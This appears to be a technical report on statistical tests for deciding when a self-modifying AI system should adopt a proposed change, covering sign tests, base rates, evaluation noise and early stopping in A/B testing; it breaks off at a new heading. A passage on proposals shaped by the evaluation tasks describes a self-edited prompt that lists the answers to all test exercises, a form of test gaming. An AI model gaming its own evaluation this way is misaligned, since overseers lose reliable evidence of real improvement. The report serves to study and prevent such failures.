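# Controlling False Promotions When AI Systems Propose Many Changes to Themselves

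## Why a higher score is not enough to accept a change

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own prompts, code, tools or model weights, and adopts some of them. A language model can write a new prompt or patch in minutes, but finding out whether the change helps is harder. The system can only test the changed version on a finite set of tasks, and the score depends partly on luck, so some of the changes it adopts do nothing and some make the system worse. Scientists face the same problem when they test many ideas on noisy data. The methods statisticians developed for them also apply to self-improving systems, with complications because each change builds on the ones before it.

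### The loop

The incumbent is the version currently in use. A proposer, usually a language model and sometimes the incumbent itself, suggests a change, and the changed version is the candidate. Both versions attempt the tasks in an evaluation set. A rule called the gate then determines from the results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, which is called a promotion. The next proposal starts from whichever version was kept.

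Suppose an agent solves programming exercises and can edit its own prompt. After reading the transcripts of some failures, it adds an instruction to run the code before submitting it. It then attempts the same 100 exercises with each prompt, and solves 60 with the old one and 64 with the new one. Should the new instruction stay?

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes "keep it if the score went up" as the near-universal rule among agents that modify themselves. This report calls that rule keep-if-better. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule in coding agents, which edit their code, count the tests that pass and keep the version that passes more. According to that paper, such systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, and the level they reach depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement.

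A run contains many decisions about whether to accept a change. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a research agent rewrote its own code for eight days. It made 99 proposals, and the gate promoted seven; two further runs ended with two and four promotions. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, although it was tuning a smaller model and not itself. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a run lasts 200 rounds with up to eight candidates in each, which makes as many as 1,600 comparisons on one evaluation set.

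### From proof to evidence

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful, so a lucky score is not enough for it to accept a change. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. A subroutine searches for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields more utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for something better. The program must therefore ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it has too little time.

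Such proofs are hard to obtain for a learning system that its designers can judge only by noisy trials. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that has a known risk of error. The test is also narrower than Schmidhuber's theorem, because it covers only whether the candidate beats the incumbent on one declared measure, not everything the system might do afterwards.

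### What the test asks

The 100 exercises are only a sample of those the agent might meet. The agent's owner cares about its true performance, which is its average score over all such exercises and over the randomness of its own runs. A candidate's true gain is its true performance minus the incumbent's. A statistical gate starts from the null hypothesis that the true gain is zero or less, and promotes the candidate only if the results would be surprising under that hypothesis. A false promotion is the promotion of a candidate whose true gain is zero or less.

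What is being tested must also stay the same. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. Evidence that one model scores higher does not show that its training procedure would produce a better model next time.

The p-value is the probability, if the candidate were no better than the incumbent, of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed. Suppose that, out of 100 exercises, the new prompt solved 12 that the old one failed and failed 8 that the old one solved. If the added line has no effect, each of those 20 exercises is a fair coin flip. A fair coin lands heads 12 or more times in 20 with probability 0.25, so the p-value is 0.25, and a worthless change could easily produce a gain of four points.

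A gate of this kind promotes a candidate when the p-value is at or below a chosen significance level, often 5%. The level caps the probability that a given worthless candidate passes. With 20 discordant tasks and a 5% level, the candidate must win at least 15 of them, and winning exactly 15 would raise the score from 60 to 70.

A stricter gate makes fewer false promotions but also rejects more real improvements. Its power is the probability that it promotes a candidate that is a real improvement of a given size. If the new line wins an average of 12 out of 20 discordant tasks, a true gain of four points, it reaches 15 wins only about 13% of the time. For 80% power on 20 discordant tasks, the true gain has to be about 12 points.

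Two further rates describe a whole run. The family-wise error rate is the probability that the run contains at least one false promotion. With independent tests at the 5% level, it reaches 51% after 14 worthless proposals and exceeds 99% after 100. The false discovery rate is the expected share of promotions that are false, with the share counted as zero in a run that promotes nothing. It never exceeds the family-wise error rate, and the two are equal when every proposal is worthless, because every promotion is then false. A run with 50 good promotions and one bad one counts as an error under the family-wise rate, although only about 2% of its promotions are false.

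### How often a worthless change passes

The keep-if-better rule ignores the size of the difference, so it promotes a worthless change whenever that change happens to score higher. With 20 discordant tasks, this happens 41% of the time; the change scores lower equally often, and the scores tie in the remaining 18% of cases. As the number of discordant tasks grows, ties become rarer and the chance of promotion approaches one half. The rule also promotes some harmful changes, since one that lowers the agent's true score by two points still scores higher about one time in four.

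These figures assume that the gate rescores both versions for each comparison. Many systems instead store the incumbent's score, which is the best so far and includes any luck that helped it win. This makes the incumbent harder to beat, but some promotions still happen by chance. If 100 equally good versions receive independent noisy scores one after another, the tenth has one chance in ten of setting a new record and the fiftieth has one in fifty. Adding up those chances for every version after the original gives about 4.2 expected promotions. The runs of Srikanth and colleagues, which used a rule of this type, produced seven, two and four promotions. The number of promotions is therefore weak evidence of whether their agent improved. Their evidence for real progress is that two of the promoted agents outscored the original on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

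### The base rate

A 5% significance level means that a worthless candidate has a 5% chance of being promoted. It does not mean that 5% of promotions are false, because the chance that a promoted candidate is worthless also depends on how many good proposals there were.

If 20 of 1,000 proposed changes are real improvements and the rest are worthless, a gate with a 5% level and 80% power promotes 80% of the real improvements, or 16, and 5% of the worthless changes, or 49. About three quarters of its 65 promotions are therefore false. Keep-if-better would do worse. Even if it promoted all 20 real improvements, it would also promote up to 490 worthless changes, so up to 96% of its promotions would be false.

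In general, write *s* for the share of proposals that are real improvements, *α* for the level and *w* for the power. The false share of promotions is then about *α*(1 − *s*) / [*α*(1 − *s*) + *ws*]. With the level at 5% and the power at 80%, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Real improvements per 1,000 proposals | Real ones promoted | Worthless ones promoted | False share of promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
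| 5 | 4 | 50 | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

False promotions outnumber real ones whenever fewer than about 6% of proposals are real improvements. In the example with 20 real improvements, reducing power from 80% to 40% raises the share of promotions that are false from 75% to 86%. Reducing that share to 5% while keeping 80% power would require a significance level of about 0.09% and far more evaluation tasks.

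For most systems, nobody knows the true value of *s*. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes, just under 3% of those it tried. Applied together to a larger model, they sped up training by 11%, so at least some of them were real improvements. ZayxShawn found that 30% to 100% of the changes accepted under keep-if-better were false, depending on the setting.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined its public logs and found that a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. On a set of software-repair tasks, the average change in score was +1.1 percentage points in the main run, and −0.7 and +0.1 in two variants. Diagnosing a particular failure also didn't help much in repairing it. Of 145 edits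 that each followed from one failed task, 12 repaired that task, compared with about 16 expected if the diagnosis had made no difference.

An average change near zero could mean that the edits did nothing, or that improvements and damage cancelled out. In the variant where every working edit replaced its parent, the changes in score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which noise alone could produce, so possibly none of those edits had any effect. In the main run the standard deviation was 7.2 points, and He estimates that real differences between edits account for a spread of about 6.4. If those real effects lie evenly around zero, about half the edits were improvements and half did damage, which is a far better base rate of improvements than 2%. With bell-shaped effects and noise of those sizes, only about 15% of keep-if-better's promotions would be false, although each false one would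 be harmful.

He also simulated runs in which the true effect of an edit averaged exactly zero. Selection alone produced a median best score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real main run. As He acknowledges, this does not rule out a better explanation. But a score can rise even if the proposer's average edit achieves nothing, in which case all the progress comes from the rule that decides which edits to keep.

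### Three sources of error

The base-rate calculation treats each proposal as a separate test of a candidate chosen without knowledge of the evaluation tasks. Real loops differ from this, and Sun and colleagues name three ways false promotions arise.

**Choosing the best of several candidates.** When a proposer submits eight candidates in a round and the gate considers the highest scorer, the selection favours lucky scores. If all eight are exactly as good as the incumbent and scores are independent, each of the nine is equally likely to come top. Ties aside, at least one candidate then beats the incumbent eight times in nine, compared with half the time for a single candidate. The same effect weakens a 5% test, because the chance that at least one of the eight passes can reach 40%. The winner's score also tends to overstate its true quality, which is known as the winner's curse.

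Even if each round tests only one candidate, false positives add up over a run. If all 1,600 candidates in one of Sun and colleagues' runs had no effect, about 80 would still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

Both errors would occur even if the gate drew fresh tasks for every round. The standard remedies for both amount to counting the tests and requiring stronger evidence from each.

**Letting later proposals depend on earlier results from the same tasks.** The coin-flip argument works because the tasks have not influenced the candidate. If the proposer sees which of the 100 exercises the agent failed and writes hints to suit them, the candidate's score on those exercises no longer estimates its score on others. In the extreme case, the new prompt lists the answers to all 100. The agent then solves the 40 exercises that the incumbent failed and still solves the other 60, which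 gives a p-value of about one in a trillion, but the prompt may be useless on any other exercise. It would pass easily even if the 5% level were divided among 1,600 tests.

Milder versions of this problem can occur without cheating, even when the proposer sees only total scores, because it can keep building on wording that happened to suit these 100 exercises. A larger evaluation set helps, but ZayxShawn points out that it mostly postpones the problem, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks while the number of comparisons grows for as long as the run continues. Sun and colleagues argue that earlier statistical gates did not control this source of error because their guarantees assume that each candidate is independent of the data used to judge it.

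### Useless changes and harmful ones

The null hypothesis that a change's true gain is zero or less covers both changes that do nothing and changes that do damage. Wu and colleagues count promotions of either kind as false and report strictly harmful ones separately. ZayxShawn does the same, but uses measured accuracy instead of true gain. A promotion is false if accuracy on 120 separate audit tasks does not rise, and harmful if it falls. One audit task is worth 0.8 percentage points, so a change with a real gain of half a point can easily count as false. Sun and colleagues allow a threshold above zero, so that a promotion is false unless the true gain exceeds some worthwhile amount, but they set the threshold to zero in their experiments.

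False promotions include both harmful changes and changes with no effect, so the same error rate can mean different amounts of harm. Wu and colleagues simulated thousands of runs in which proposals could help, do nothing or do harm. They compared a gate that tests each proposal at the 5% level with a stricter one that limits errors over the whole run. The stricter gate made false promotions in far fewer runs, but at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were changes with no effect, so it prevented almost no loss of performance. In another of their experiments, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical solver after a quick look at eight tasks, and every run with a false promotion contained at least one harmful change.

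A change with no effect on performance can still lengthen the prompt or complicate the code, and later proposals build on it even though no evidence supports it. Designers have to decide whether this justifies a stricter gate, and recent systems differ. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose gate accepts a change if the score falls by no more than 0.03 on either of two groups of tasks and the cost stays within 1.5 times the incumbent's. By design, a change with no effect can pass that gate. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the opposite policy, which works on itself overnight and keeps an edit only when it does clearly better in tests. The edit it kept had done better in five tests and worse in none. On most nights, the agent withdrew everything it had written.

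## Comparing the candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks

When the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, neither can win just because its tasks were easier, as could happen if the gate gave them separate sets. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes pairing as a way to gain precision without adding tasks, because even unrelated language models tend to do badly on the same questions.

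Pairing removes only the variation that the two versions share, so everything except the change being tested has to stay the same. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compares two memory systems for chatbots, using a language model to mark the answers. Such judges can favour longer answers, so both systems received the same formatting instruction. The judge also did not know which system had written each answer.

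### The sign test

A task that both versions solve, or that both fail, gives no information about which is better. The comparison therefore uses only the discordant tasks, counting each as a win if the candidate solves it and a loss if the incumbent does.

Let *a* be the probability that a randomly drawn task is a win, and *b* the probability that it is a loss. The share of discordant tasks is then *d* = *a* + *b*, and the true gain is Δ = *a* − *b*. A discordant task is a win with probability *a*/*d* = 1/2 + Δ/(2*d*), so the true gain is zero or less exactly when this probability is at most 1/2.

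The coin-flip calculation used earlier for 20 discordant tasks therefore works for any number of them. If the candidate wins *W* of *M* discordant tasks, the p-value is the probability of at least *W* heads in *M* flips:

p = [C(M, W) + C(M, W + 1) + … + C(M, M)] / 2ᴹ

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *M*. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, it wins discordant tasks less often than a fair coin lands heads, so a high count of wins is even less likely. Sun and colleagues prove that a useless or harmful candidate passes with a probability no greater than the chosen level, whatever the number of discordant tasks. This is the exact one-sided sign test, also called the one-sided McNemar test.

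Suppose the two versions attempt 500 tasks and agree on 435 of them. The candidate wins 40 of the other 65 and loses 25, so its score is three points higher. The p-value is about 0.04, just low enough to pass a single test at the 5% level. With 39 wins and 26 losses, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

The same result is far too weak for a run of 1,000 tests. Dividing a 5% allowance equally among them gives each test a level of 0.00005. The candidate would then need to win 49 of the 65 discordant tasks, a gain of 6.6 points.

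The p-value does not depend on how many tasks the two versions agreed on. Forty wins and 25 losses give a p-value of 0.04 whether they come from 100 tasks or 10,000, although the measured gain is 15 percentage points on 100 tasks and 0.15 on 10,000. A gate should therefore also record the size of the gain.

The test also requires that the candidate be fixed before the gate draws the tasks, and that the number of tasks be fixed before anyone sees results. A gate that stops when the count looks good needs a different test, such as one based on an e-process. The tasks must also be independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating those questions as independent made the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, about three times too small. Since that error shrinks with the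 square root of the number of independent questions, DROP was only about as informative as a test with a ninth as many questions, all independent. Coding tasks taken from the same repository could cause the same problem.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

We can find the required number of tasks by scoring each win as +1, each loss as −1 and every other task as 0. The average of these scores is the measured gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that a single score has variance *d* − Δ², which is close to *d* when the gain is small. The standard error over *n* tasks is therefore about √(*d*/*n*).

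The gate promotes the candidate when the measured gain exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. It is 1.64 for a 5% level. For a real improvement to pass 80% of the time, its true gain must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Calling this second number z_β and solving for *n* gives

n = d(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

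With a true gain of two percentage points and 15% of tasks discordant, a test needs about 2,300 tasks at the 5% level and about 8,400 at the 0.005% level. The exact test needs slightly more because the number of wins must be a whole number.

| Level | Tasks for a true gain of 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 370 | 2,300 | 9,300 |
| 0.005 | 700 | 4,400 | 17,500 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
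| 0.00005 | 1,300 | 8,400 | 33,600 |

Making the level a thousand times stricter requires less than four times as many tasks. The tail of the normal curve falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so the threshold only rises from 1.64 to 3.89 standard errors. For a two-point gain, each tenfold reduction in the level adds about 2,000 tasks. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

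Sun and colleagues prove a similar rule for their own gate. With large evaluation sets and strict levels, the smallest gain the gate reliably detects is about √(2*dL*/*n*), where *L* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the error allowance for that comparison.

Many benchmarks are too small to detect the gains that developers hope to find. With 500 tasks and the same 15% discordance, 80% power requires a true gain of 4.3 points at a significance level of 0.05 and 8.2 points at 0.00005. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, re-examines a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

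The smallest gain that can reach significance is smaller than the gain a test will reliably detect. In the comparison of chatbot memories, the two systems disagreed on 512 of 1,985 questions, and the smallest significant lead was 2.2 points under a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. A true lead of 2.2 points would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching significance (80% power), the true lead would have to be about 3.1 points.

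The required number of tasks also grows in proportion to the share that are discordant. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of either model. Two models that each solve 60% of tasks would therefore disagree on about 24%, and detecting a two-point gain at the 5% level would take about 3,700 tasks. Without pairing, each version would need its own set of about 7,400.

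### Where the noise comes from

The measured gain depends both on which tasks are in the evaluation set and on chance within each attempt. Suppose each version attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times. Following the decomposition that Miller and Wang both use, the variance of the measured gain is

(T + R/K) / n

*T* measures how much the candidate's true advantage varies from task to task, and *R* measures the randomness of single attempts. More tasks reduce both parts, while repeated attempts reduce only the part that comes from *R*.

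In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's results vary by running it three times on the 812 web-browsing tasks in the WebArena benchmark. It solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once and 43.3% all three times, so its result changed on about 22% of them. When three attempts do not all agree, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two runs of the unchanged agent therefore differed on about 15% of tasks on average, the same discordance as in the table above.

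In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 coding agents, each a different combination of model, software and settings. They ran each agent ten times on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With noise of that size, a second run of an unchanged agent beats the first by two points or more about one time in six.

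Small differences early in an attempt can change its result. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens, or pieces of text, before their wording diverged. One searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Developers often try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied, partly because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero for another reason. It can turn the randomness within each question into a difference between questions, which repeated attempts cannot average away. For example, a model may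 now always correctly answer a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time.

When most of the noise comes from variation between attempts at the same task, repeating attempts helps a lot. Wang estimates that a significant result on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, requires a gap of 11 points with unpaired single attempts, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many attempts per problem. For the same number of attempts, new tasks are better than repeats because they reduce both parts of the variance, but good tasks are often scarce.

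Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so a gate must not count them as separate tasks in the sign test. It should average the scores within each task and test the differences between the candidate's and the incumbent's averages. Sun and colleagues give a lower confidence bound that works for such fractional scores.

Repeated runs on the same tasks cannot show that a gain extends to other tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point gain on the same 500 tasks with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point gain about 36. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat their own answers every time, one getting 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Repeating the test would reproduce the gap exactly, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

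Running the incumbent against itself is one way to check a comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. If a gate with a 5% significance level promotes an identical copy in much more than 5% of trials, it underestimates the noise or treats the two sides differently.

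### A checkpoint and the recipe that made it

When a candidate is a newly trained model, its performance also depends on chance during training. A training seed determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each checkpoint, or saved set of weights, comes from one seed. A lucky seed can raise the checkpoint's performance on many tasks at once, so adding more tasks does not average out that luck.

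A checkpoint that is truly better than the incumbent is still better for its user, even if it came from a lucky training run. The luck matters only to someone judging the training recipe. Wang compared pairs of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance alone would explain, so some of those checkpoints really were better than others.

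In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program trained three copies of an image classifier for 20 more passes through the data, each at a different learning rate, and picked the copy that did best on development images. It compared this candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The candidate won on 3,941 draws and lost on 954, a net gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate promoted it.

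The next candidate, trained from the promoted one, had gained 0.4 points on the development images. In the test it won 401 draws and lost 405, and the gate rejected it. The two versions disagreed on only 3% of draws, so the test was sensitive. By the formula above, a true gain of 0.4 points would have passed about nine times in ten.

The first promotion showed that one checkpoint was better on that pool of images, but not that the chosen learning rate was better in general, since the program had trained only one copy at each rate. To test a recipe, Wu and colleagues require each paired observation to come from a new run of both the candidate and incumbent recipes. Suppose the true average gain is one point, and the difference between the two recipes varies across pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the same arithmetic, the test then needs about 14 pairs at the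 5% level and about 50 at a level of 0.00005.

The distinction also applies to agents that improve by writing notes for themselves, where the finished notes are like a checkpoint and the method of writing them is like a training recipe. Ye and colleagues repeated whole runs of two such methods on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. The standard deviation between runs was higher than for the same agent without notes in 17 of 24 cases. One of the methods, ReasoningBank, widened the gap between the best and worst of three runs on WebArena's GitLab tasks from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

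Part of the reason is that early accidents enter the notes and affect later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a route from the straight-line distance. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier the trick entered the notes, the more often the agent used it.

The evidence that memory increases the variation is limited. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, and both methods share the same baseline runs. In further tests of ReasoningBank, the variation rose in seven of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that single runs are unreliable is stronger, because the gaps between identical runs were large with all three models.

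Those repeated runs also leave it unclear whether the method helps. Over six runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.2% to 55.6%, with a p-value of 0.07. Task order mattered more. The benchmark's usual order tends to put easier tasks first. In two shuffled orders, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, below the agent without a memory. Notes from one good run might deserve promotion, but that run alone would be poor evidence that the method used to write them helps.

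Research agents vary in a similar way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of an agent on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Gains from engineering, such as a stronger underlying model, tended to reappear in every run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

### Requiring a minimum gain or tolerating a loss

The sign test checks whether the true gain is above zero, but a change that adds complexity might not be worth keeping for a tenth of a point. A designer can instead set a minimum useful gain *γ* and test the null hypothesis that the true gain is *γ* or less.

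In other cases a small loss of performance is acceptable, for example when the candidate costs half as much to run or has much simpler code. The noninferiority margin *m* is the largest acceptable loss. The null hypothesis is then that the true gain is −*m* or less, meaning that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least *m*. A promotion is an error only if that hypothesis is true, so promoting a slightly worse candidate can be correct. These small losses can add up over a run because each promoted candidate becomes the next incumbent.

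The coin-flip calculation no longer works for either hypothesis, because the candidate's chance of winning a discordant task now depends on the unknown share *d*. For example, if the true gain is exactly *γ*, that chance is 1/2 + *γ*/(2*d*). The gate can instead calculate a lower confidence bound for the gain and promote the candidate if the bound is above *γ* or −*m*, depending on the hypothesis. A 95% lower bound exceeds the true gain in at most 5% of evaluations.

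In the example with 40 wins and 25 losses, the measured gain is 3 points and the standard error is 1.6 points. The approximate lower bound is 3 − 1.64 × 1.6, or about 0.4 points. The candidate therefore passes a test for any gain but fails one that requires a gain of at least one point. It would also pass a noninferiority test with any margin.

A noninferiority test still requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. Suppose another candidate wins 30 of the 500 tasks and loses 33. Its score is only 0.6 points lower, and the difference is far from significant. But its lower bound is about −3.2 points, so it fails a test with a two-point margin. A gate that promoted every candidate without a significant loss would be easiest to pass when the evaluation set was smallest.

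The sample-size formula still applies if Δ is the distance between the true gain and the threshold. With the same 5% level, 80% power and 15% discordance, a candidate with a true gain of two points needs about 2,300 tasks to show that it is better at all, and about 9,300 to show that it is better by more than one point. A change with no effect on performance needs about 2,300 tasks to show that it is less than two points worse than the incumbent, and about 9,300 to show that it is less than one point worse.

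The designer has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since almost any candidate would pass a threshold chosen afterwards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this rule in its equivalence tests, which use limits fixed in advance to check whether a difference is small in both directions.

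## What online experiments show about stopping early

The sign test is valid only if the gate fixes the number of tasks before any results come in. This can look wasteful when a candidate has won 12 discordant tasks and lost three after 100 of a planned 500 tasks, since promoting it then would avoid running the other 400. Companies that test changes to their websites are also tempted to stop early, and researchers have studied thousands of their experiments.

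In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a page to a random half of its visitors and a changed version to the other half, then compares how many in each half click or buy. The current version corresponds to the incumbent and the changed version to the candidate. Many testing platforms display a p-value that updates as visitors arrive. Peeking means checking the results as they come in and stopping the experiment when they look good, while using a statistical test designed for a single look.

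### How repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose a gate is set to run 500 tasks but calculates a p-value after every 100, and promotes the candidate the first time the p-value is 5% or lower. A worthless candidate has five chances to pass. If it gets lucky on the first 100 tasks, the gate promotes it before later results can offset the luck, whereas bad luck only leads to more testing.

The chances do not add up as quickly as they would in separate tests, because each look includes all the earlier results. Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, while ten looks at one growing sample do so 19% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how the error grows. For normally distributed data, equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% test, the figures are:

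| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A gate normally uses a one-sided test, for which the error is slightly lower, about 13% after five looks and 17% after ten.

With unlimited looks, the false positive rate approaches 100%. The p-value depends on the z-score, which is the number of standard errors by which the candidate leads. As the sample grows, the early results make up a smaller part of that score. Once the sample is 100 times larger, the correlation between the old and new z-scores is only 0.1, so a worthless candidate gets an almost independent 5% chance of passing. A test that never ends gives it infinitely many such chances, although each takes 100 times as much data as the one before. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that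 the false positive rate can be more than double its nominal level at 10,000 observations, a common size for an A/B test.

Stopping early also exaggerates the gain. If 15 of the first 100 tasks are discordant, a candidate must win at least 12 of them to reach the 5% level, so even a worthless candidate that passes at this first look appears to have gained at least nine points. If 75 of 500 tasks are discordant, 46 wins are enough, which is a measured gain of 3.4 points.

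Small samples exaggerate effects even when nobody peeks. One published A/B test, with 919 visits, found that rounding the corners of web buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in three experiments, each with about two million users or more and a length fixed in advance. They measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

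### How often experimenters peek

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Its dashboard showed each variation's "chance to beat baseline", which was one minus the one-sided p-value, rounded to a whole percentage. A test at 89.4% appeared as 89%, and one at 89.6% as 90%. The evidence in these two tests is almost the same, so if experimenters are much more likely to stop the second, the displayed number is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

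The researchers found such a jump, and estimated that about 73% of experimenters stop when a positive effect reaches 90% confidence. An earlier draft, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, put the share at 57%, based on the 373 of 916 experimenters whose tests came close to the threshold. The draft detected the jump only for some definitions of "close". The data are therefore stronger evidence that peeking happens than of exactly how common it is.

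*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* analyzed 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform and reached a different conclusion. If people stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, many final p-values should lie just below that threshold. The researchers found essentially no sign of this.

*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), an earlier version of the study, tested how much peeking its method could detect. The researchers took real experiments and discarded all data after the first day the p-value was below 0.05. If experimenters had intended to stop this way in 30% of tests, the method would have detected it at least 95% of the time, but at 10%, only about 20% of the time. The study's result is evidence against widespread peeking at that threshold, but not against occasional peeking.

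Both findings may be right. They concern different platforms and different measures of success. Also, Berman and colleagues found their clearest evidence at a displayed 90%, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.20, and people who stop there would not create an excess of p-values just below 0.05.

Experimenters had the opportunity to peek at results and stop when they looked significant. In the 2020 version, 29.9% of experiments had a p-value below 0.05 on at least one day. The median experiment lasted 28 days, and by the classic calculation, 28 daily looks at a change with no effect would produce at least one such p-value about 27% of the time.

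### How many ideas work

A significant result can be false even when nobody peeks. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published estimates of how many tested ideas really improve a company's main measure. They then applied the base-rate formula used earlier to calculate the false share of promotions, assuming no peeking and a 2.5% significance level, because only the positive half of a two-sided 5% test counts as a success.

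| Organisation | Ideas that succeed | False share of wins at 80% power | False share of wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% |

At a one-sided 5% level, Airbnb's 26% would become 42%. These figures are rough because the companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates, but they still show that professional teams with plenty of data often test ideas that do not work.

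Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and concluded that about 70% of the changes had no effect. Three methods of estimating the false discovery rate from these results gave 18% to 25% at the two-sided 5% significance level and 28% to 37% at the 10% level. A manager who adopts changes that are significant at 5% should therefore expect about one in five to do nothing.

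Berman and Van den Bulte attribute these rates mostly to the large share of changes with no effect rather than to low power. If 70% of changes have no effect, the formula gives a false discovery rate of 10% even with perfect power. Rates of 18% to 25% correspond to an average power of roughly 35% to 55%, so low power probably contributes as well.

### What peeking adds

To separate the effect of peeking from the base rate, Berman and colleagues compared each experiment's result on its last day with its result a day earlier, before the final look could have prompted anyone to stop. They estimate that peeking raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40% among tests that experimenters stopped at the 90% threshold. In the earlier draft, the rate across all tests rose from 33% to 38% at that threshold, and from 23% to 27% at 95%. Most of the false discoveries would therefore have happened without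 peeking. The comparison is rough because it removes only the last day's influence on the decision to stop.

An automatic gate that always stops at the first significant result would do more damage. In the earlier example with 20 real improvements among 1,000 proposals, a single look made 75% of promotions false. With ten looks, the number of worthless changes the gate promotes more than triples, from 49 to about 167. Even if it also promotes all 20 real improvements, 89% of its promotions are false. That share rises by only 14 points because it was already high.

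Peeking has a larger effect on the false share when the proposer is better. If 300 of the 1,000 proposals are real improvements, the false share is 13% with one look and about 30% with ten.

### Ways to stop early safely

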